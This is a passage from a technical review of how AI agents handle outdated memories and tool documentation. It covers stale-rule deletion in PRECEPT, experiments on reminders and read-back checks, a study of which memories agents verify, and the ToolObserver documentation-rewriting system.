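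Only the count triggers deletion. A rule that fails on every second use would stay in memory indefinitely, and its confidence would settle at 0.25 after each failure and 0.5 after each success. This could happen to a rule with a missing condition, such as "4 is the highest", which might hold in one interface but not in another while the agent alternates between them. Deleting that rule would also be a mistake, because it only needs to name the interface where it applies.

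Deleting a rule also has to include deleting any copies of it. PRECEPT adds the current list of rules to the agent's instructions each time it loads the instructions, so a deleted rule disappears from that list. But a language model also sometimes rewrites the main part of the instructions and can work learned rules into the text. Deleting a rule from the list wouldn't remove a sentence based on it.

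### How long an outdated rule survives

Shahmansoori calculates how likely an outdated rule is to survive. Suppose that a tool has changed, so that the rule now fails on every use, and that the agent notices each failure with probability d, independently of the others. The probability that it misses θ failures in a row is

(1 − d)^θ

where θ is the number of failures that triggers deletion. Shahmansoori treats this as an upper bound on the chance that the rule is still there after θ uses. With θ = 2 and d = 0.95, the bound is 0.0025. For agents that store their lessons as text, Shahmansoori uses d = 0.60, which gives 0.16, or 64 times as much. Both values of d are assumptions, and no experiment measured them.

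When failures are silent, d can be much lower, because the agent has to read back the stored data to notice them. In *Experience Rot*, agents with out-of-date experience read the data back after their first write in about 30% of runs. With d = 0.3, the bound is 0.49.

Even that figure is too optimistic for PRECEPT, which deletes a rule only after the agent notices two failures in a row. The chance that an outdated rule survives two uses is therefore 1 − d². The formula gives a lower chance because it counts the rule as surviving only if the agent misses both failures. A missed failure looks like a success and resets PRECEPT's count, so the agent follows the outdated rule (1 + d)/d² times on average before PRECEPT deletes it.

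| Chance of noticing a failure | Shahmansoori's bound | Chance of surviving two uses | Average uses before deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.25% | 9.75% | 2.2 |
| 60% | 16% | 64% | 4.4 |
| 30% | 49% | 91% | 14.4 |

The 30% is also an average over very different agents, including some that always read back their writes and some that never did. An agent that never reads back its writes has d = 0 for silent failures, so it would keep the outdated rule forever.

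### Deleting a correct rule by mistake

A low threshold removes outdated rules quickly, but it also removes correct rules after a few chance failures. Suppose a rule is correct, but 10% of calls fail for unrelated reasons, such as an overloaded service. The probability that two given consecutive uses both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. By the earlier formula, PRECEPT would delete the correct rule after an average of 110 uses.

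The next table compares thresholds, assuming that chance failures are independent and that the agent notices all of them, since a timeout or overload normally produces an error message.

| Failures in a row before deletion | Average uses of an outdated rule, 95% of failures noticed | Average uses of an outdated rule, 30% noticed | Average uses before losing a correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 10 |
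| 2 | 2.2 | 14.4 | 110 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 51.5 | 1,110 |

If the agent notices nearly every failure, a threshold of three leads to only one more failed use than a threshold of two and protects correct rules ten times as long. If it notices 30% of failures, the same protection requires about 37 more failed uses. Improving the checking therefore helps more than changing the threshold.

Chance failures are often not independent. During an outage, every call fails, and an agent that kept working would delete every rule it used twice. PRECEPT classifies timeouts as retryable errors, but only when deciding which options to rule out. The published deletion algorithm counts all failures alike. A safer version would ignore errors unrelated to the content of the call.

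### Recovery after the correct answers change

Shahmansoori tested how PRECEPT recovers when its rules go out of date. The agents first trained on each combination of conditions three times. Shahmansoori then changed the hidden formula that sets the correct answers, which altered more than 93% of them, and presented each combination to the agents four more times. Each task allowed three retries. Shahmansoori ran the experiment ten times, but external API failures left only eight runs for the last shipping encounter.

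| Tests and encounter | PRECEPT, first try | PRECEPT, after retries | Reflexion, first try | ExpeL, first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping, 1st | 28.3% | 72.7% | 40.0% | 35.7% |
| Shipping, 2nd | 72.7% | 76.7% | 43.7% | 53.3% |
| Shipping, 3rd | 75.8% | 92.2% | 64.3% | 65.8% |
| Shipping, 4th | 83.3% | 100% | 43.8% | 77.1% |
| Software, 1st | 37.5% | 37.5% | 11.5% | 7.0% |
| Software, 2nd | 37.5% | 48.7% | 19.8% | 14.5% |
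| Software, 3rd | 48.7% | 58.2% | 16.5% | 13.5% |
| Software, 4th | 60.7% | 69.0% | 19.8% | 29.7% |

In the shipping tests, PRECEPT started below both other agents, which Shahmansoori attributes to rules that were now "confidently wrong". It finished well above Reflexion, but its lead over ExpeL was small compared with the 95% confidence intervals, which were about plus or minus 30 percentage points for both. PRECEPT led throughout the software tests.

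The figures suggest that PRECEPT recovered mainly by overwriting old rules, without waiting for a second failure. When a retry succeeds, PRECEPT saves the new solution under the same key. If so, the first-try success rate in each encounter should match the success rate after retries in the previous one, and it nearly does. In the shipping tests, 72.7% of tasks succeeded after retries in the first encounter, and the same share succeeded on the first try in the second. In the software tests, the corresponding pairs are 37.5% and 37.5%, 48.7% and 48.7%, and 58.2% and 60.7%. Shahmansoori didn't run the test with deletion switched off, so how much deletion contributed is unknown.

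Old rules can't account for every failure or every success in the first encounter. An agent that always followed its old rules would have succeeded only where the answer hadn't changed, which is less than 7% of cases across the two sets of tests. PRECEPT did better than that, so in some tasks it must have had no rule, had learned a wrong rule in training that happened to become right, or tried something else.

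PRECEPT's list of failed options can also go out of date. The system keeps this list between tasks and doesn't retry anything on it, but an option that failed before a change may be the right one afterwards. With four ports and four attempts, an agent that never repeats a failed port should always find the right one, yet PRECEPT failed in 27% of first shipping encounters even after retries. Old entries on the list may have excluded the right port in some of these tasks. They can't have excluded it permanently, because every task succeeded by the fourth encounter.

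In all these tests, a wrong choice returns an error, so the agent can notice every failure. The change also happens only once. The results therefore show how quickly PRECEPT relearns after visible failures, but not what it would do if the service accepted the old port and sent the shipment to the wrong place.

### Reminders to check the documentation

Xu and colleagues looked for ways to help agents whose failures are silent. They added different texts to the final task, while the agent's out-of-date experience stayed in the conversation. A dash means they didn't test the combination.

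| Added to the final task | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% | 4.0 / 4.8 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | – | 3.9 |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% | – | 4.0 |
| The same instruction, beside the request | 99% | 25% | 3.7 / 5.1 |
| The documentation itself, in the system prompt | 54% | – | 3.5 |
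| The documentation itself, beside the request | 99% | – | 2.9 |
| Instruction to read back and correct | 91% | 69% | 6.5 / 10.6 |

Where two figures stand in the last column, the second is for incomplete documentation. With valid experience, agents needed about three calls.

The update notice gave the date of the update and referred agents to the documentation, but they searched it in only 7% of these runs. Labelling a memory file with the version of the service also helped only slightly, raising success from 72% to 77%. Putting the current documentation next to the memory file raised success to 89%.

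The position of an instruction mattered more than its content. Putting the instruction to read the documentation in the system prompt, which comes before the conversation, made agents do worse than giving them no instruction. They followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the final ones, possibly because the first search left the old documentation in the conversation and the agents relied on that copy instead of searching again. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash considered searching again but concluded, "I already know the format from the previous search". Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A developer who tests such a system-prompt reminder on a new agent would see it work and have no warning that it stops working later.

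Beside the request, the same instruction made every agent search, but this helped only when the documentation contained the answer.

When the agent's experience was still valid, the reminder did not change the success rate, but it raised the average number of model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and the amount of text the model had to read by 40%. Whether the reminder is worthwhile depends on how often tools change. These figures imply about 115 extra calls for each failure prevented if a tool has changed in 1% of tasks, and about ten if it has changed in 10%.

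### Reading back the result

The read-back instruction is to read the stored data, compare it with the request and correct any mismatch before reporting that a task is complete. It was the only remedy that helped substantially with incomplete documentation. The agents still used the old call first in nearly every run, but then saw the result and tried again.

The 91% and the 69% aren't directly comparable, because Xu and colleagues put the instruction in the system prompt for the first and beside the request for the second. The instruction's position can't explain the lower figure, though, since all the agents with incomplete documentation read back their writes. They still had to work out the right value. Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in 96% of these tasks and Muse-Glimmer-30B in 21%. Agents succeeded 81% of the time when the numbering of months had changed but 56% when the unit of duration had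 changed, perhaps because an agent that sees the wrong month can count one forward or back.

Reading writes back also makes rule invalidation more useful. With the instruction to do so in the system prompt, agents read back 92% of their first writes. If they noticed every error they saw, PRECEPT would delete an outdated rule after an average of 2.3 uses instead of 14.4.

But agents don't notice every error they see. In another test, the service itself returned the stored data after each write, so the agent didn't have to ask for it. This raised the success rate from 45% to 79% and took an average of 4.6 calls. In 59 of the 77 runs that still failed, the returned data showed the mistake, but the agent didn't try again. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 33% to 98%, but MiniMax-M3 only from 7% to 43%.

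A tool's provider can make the tool return the stored data, and this one change covers all users. A provider could also reject unknown fields, which would turn some silent failures into errors. Xu and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. Rejecting unknown fields would catch "attendees" in a calendar that expects "guests", but it wouldn't help with a reversed priority scale, where 1 and 4 are both valid.

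A read-back reveals an error only after the write. In these tests, the agent could correct an event or a priority without lasting harm, but it can't take back a payment or an email, so it has to check such actions beforehand. For example, the mail client in *Experience Rot* lets the agent save a reply as a draft and read the list of recipients before sending it. Where a tool has no draft or test mode, the agent can first try the uncertain value on something unimportant.

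### Choosing what to check with a limited budget

Deleting rules after they fail also misses outdated prohibitions. If a note tells the agent never to do something, the agent doesn't do it, so the note can't fail and can stay in memory long after the reason for it has gone. The agent can discover this only by going back to the note's source, and an agent with many notes can't check them all.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studies which notes agents choose to check. An agent managing a business inherits six one-line memories, each with a link to the record it came from. According to one memory, a targeted discount led to lost customers and must not be used again. A later record withdraws this warning, but nobody has updated the memory. The agent may open the records behind two memories of its choice before responding to a competitor's price cut, and the discount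 is the tempting response. If it opens the record behind the warning, it also receives the later record.

Nakayashiki first ran this experiment with six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models checked the warning in 20.1% of runs, but when the same memory contained a neutral statement instead, they checked it in 66.9%. They therefore checked the memory less often when it sounded settled, even though that version determined the decision.

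In the 150 runs where the warning was out of date and the agent chose its own checks, the agent obeyed the warning 116 times. It made the decision supported by the current record behind the warning in all 32 runs where it opened that record, but in only 2 of the 118 where it did not. When Nakayashiki replaced one of the agent's two checks with the record, the number of decisions in line with it rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Across ten other models, the number rose from 92 to 247 out of 250.

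No real system could use this replacement, because it depends on knowing which memory is out of date. As a measurement, it shows that the agents could use the correction once they had it, and that most failures came from the choice of what to check.

With a larger budget, the agents did reach the warning:

| Records the agent may open, out of six | Runs in which it checked the outdated warning | Expected from random choice |
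|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

When the agents had only one or two checks, they checked the warning less often than if they had chosen at random, but with four they checked it more often. They gave it a low priority rather than avoiding it altogether, so they left it out when they had few checks.

Nakayashiki also tried to improve the agents' own choices by adding the date of the latest record to each memory. This didn't help, although the result is too uncertain to rule out a small effect. Three of the six memories had newer records, and a date shows only that something changed, not whether the change matters. In Xu and colleagues' tests, agents mostly ignored a similar update notice.

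A sentence advising agents to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition on one of the options they were considering worked much better. Nakayashiki tested it with a set of memories that contained three such limits, one of them outdated. With a single check, agents chose the outdated limit in 43.7% of runs, compared with 0.3% without the advice and 33% for a random choice among the three limits. With two checks, they reached the outdated limit in 99.7% of runs, and decisions that matched the current record rose from 16 to 150 out of 150. A similar sentence recommending the oldest memories had no effect.

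The advice suited this test because the outdated memory was also the one that blocked the tempting option. If the outdated memory had been about something else, agents following the advice would have used their checks on limits that were still valid. The test also used only six memories, all written by the researcher, so the percentages don't show how often agents miss outdated warnings in practice.

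Under a more general rule, an agent would check memories in order of expected loss, which is the chance that a memory is out of date multiplied by the loss from acting on it if it is. A warning with a 5% chance of being outdated and a possible loss of 20 would come before a note with a 30% chance and a possible loss of 1. A memory that couldn't affect the current decision has an expected loss of zero and needs no check, however old it is.

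### Rewriting documentation from experience

If a check shows that the document is wrong or incomplete, the agent can save the correction in its own notes, but other agents will then make the same mistake. Another option is to correct the document itself. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, built a system called ToolObserver that does this in a loop:

1. An agent attempts some tasks with the current documentation, which may be empty at first.
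2. The system records the agent's reasoning, its calls and what the tools returned.
3. A second language model, the editor, reads these records and rewrites the description of each tool.
4. The agent tries again with the new descriptions.

When many tasks use the same tools, the system first works through a set of training tasks. The editor sees the records in batches of ten, together with the correct answers or another measure of success, and proposes a new description for each batch. It then merges the proposals and keeps the lessons that recur across batches. When the tools are new and there is only one task, the editor has no correct answer to check against. It repeats the loop up to ten times and stops early if it finds nothing to change.

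Hallinan and colleagues tested this on three kinds of tools with poor documentation. The first kind was ordinary functions, such as one that returns the weather, with meaningless names and some or all of their documentation removed. With all of it removed, GPT-5 completed 80% of tasks after using ToolObserver, compared with 44% after Play2Prompt, an earlier method that tries out each tool separately. When only the parameters were missing from the documentation, the models called the functions without any values and never succeeded. ToolObserver raised success to 86%, close to the 95% they achieved with the original documentation. It also used 3.5 to 7.5 times fewer tokens than Play2Prompt.

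The other two kinds are harder to describe. In the chess tests, each tool suggests a move, and the agent has to learn which tool to use. In one version, each tool plays well in only one phase of the game and makes random moves in the others. In a second version, the tools differ in strength. In the search tests, each tool covers documents on a different subject. These are GPT-5's results:

| Test and measure | Without useful documentation | With ToolObserver | With accurate documentation |
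|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, tools for different phases, best tool chosen | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Chess, tools of different strength, best tool chosen | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Search by subject, correct answers | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| Search by subject plus a general search, correct answers | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

The last result recovers only 0.3 points of the 6-point gap, though Hallinan and colleagues call this a significant part. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and a current model would probably learn more from the same records. The pattern still makes sense for any model, because one call to a function with a missing value often reveals what is wrong, while a single chess move reveals little about the strength of the engine that suggested it.

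### Mistaken lessons in the documentation

The descriptions that ToolObserver wrote for the chess tools show what can go wrong. Three of the four tools for different phases received a description that roughly matches their behaviour. The fourth didn't, and neither did the tools of different strength:

| What the tool does | What the editor wrote |
|---|---|
| Plays well in the opening and randomly afterwards | Best in simplified positions, especially endgames |
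| Plays the strongest chess of three tools | Best for defending and limiting risk |
| Plays the weakest chess of three tools | Ideal where concrete calculation can resolve the tension |

An agent that followed the first description would choose the opening tool in an endgame and get random moves. The editor may have misread the ratings it received during training, when the agent played ten moves from a given position and a chess engine rated the result. A random move can't lower the rating much in a position that is already lost, so the tool may have looked like a safe choice there.

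The merging step can't remove this kind of error, because it discards lessons that appear in only one batch, while a misleading pattern in the scores will appear in many. Better results don't prove that every sentence is right either. With these descriptions of the four phase tools, GPT-5's Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength in chess) rose from 728 to 1020, even though one description was badly wrong.

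A weaker editor makes such errors more likely. In one part of the function tests, GPT-5-mini completed 62% of tasks when GPT-5 edited the documentation, 54% when GPT-5-mini edited it, and 48% when o3, an older model, edited it.

Silent failures are more dangerous in the version for new tools, where the editor has no correct answers. Suppose the priority scale has reversed, and an agent sends 4 for an urgent task and receives the usual success message. An editor reading this record could add "use 4 for the highest priority" to the reference page. The loop would then stop, because further attempts would produce the same message and the editor would see nothing to change.

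This mistake would be harder to find in the documentation than in an agent's notes. Before the edit, a detector could report that the page and the note disagreed. After the edit, both contain the same error, so the detector has no conflict to report. Other agents would read the sentence as documentation, with no sign that it came from one unchecked call, and would add their own silent failures as further confirmation.

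An editor should use only confirmed results, such as those checked by a read-back. It should keep the original text and add the correction beside it, with the date, the version and the number of trials, so that later readers can tell the provider's statement from an agent's observation. The system should test the correction on a new call before letting it replace anything.

Rules about what an agent is allowed to do should stay outside this loop, because a successful call doesn't prove them wrong. The editor can report that a service doesn't enforce a rule, but only the people responsible for the rule can change it.
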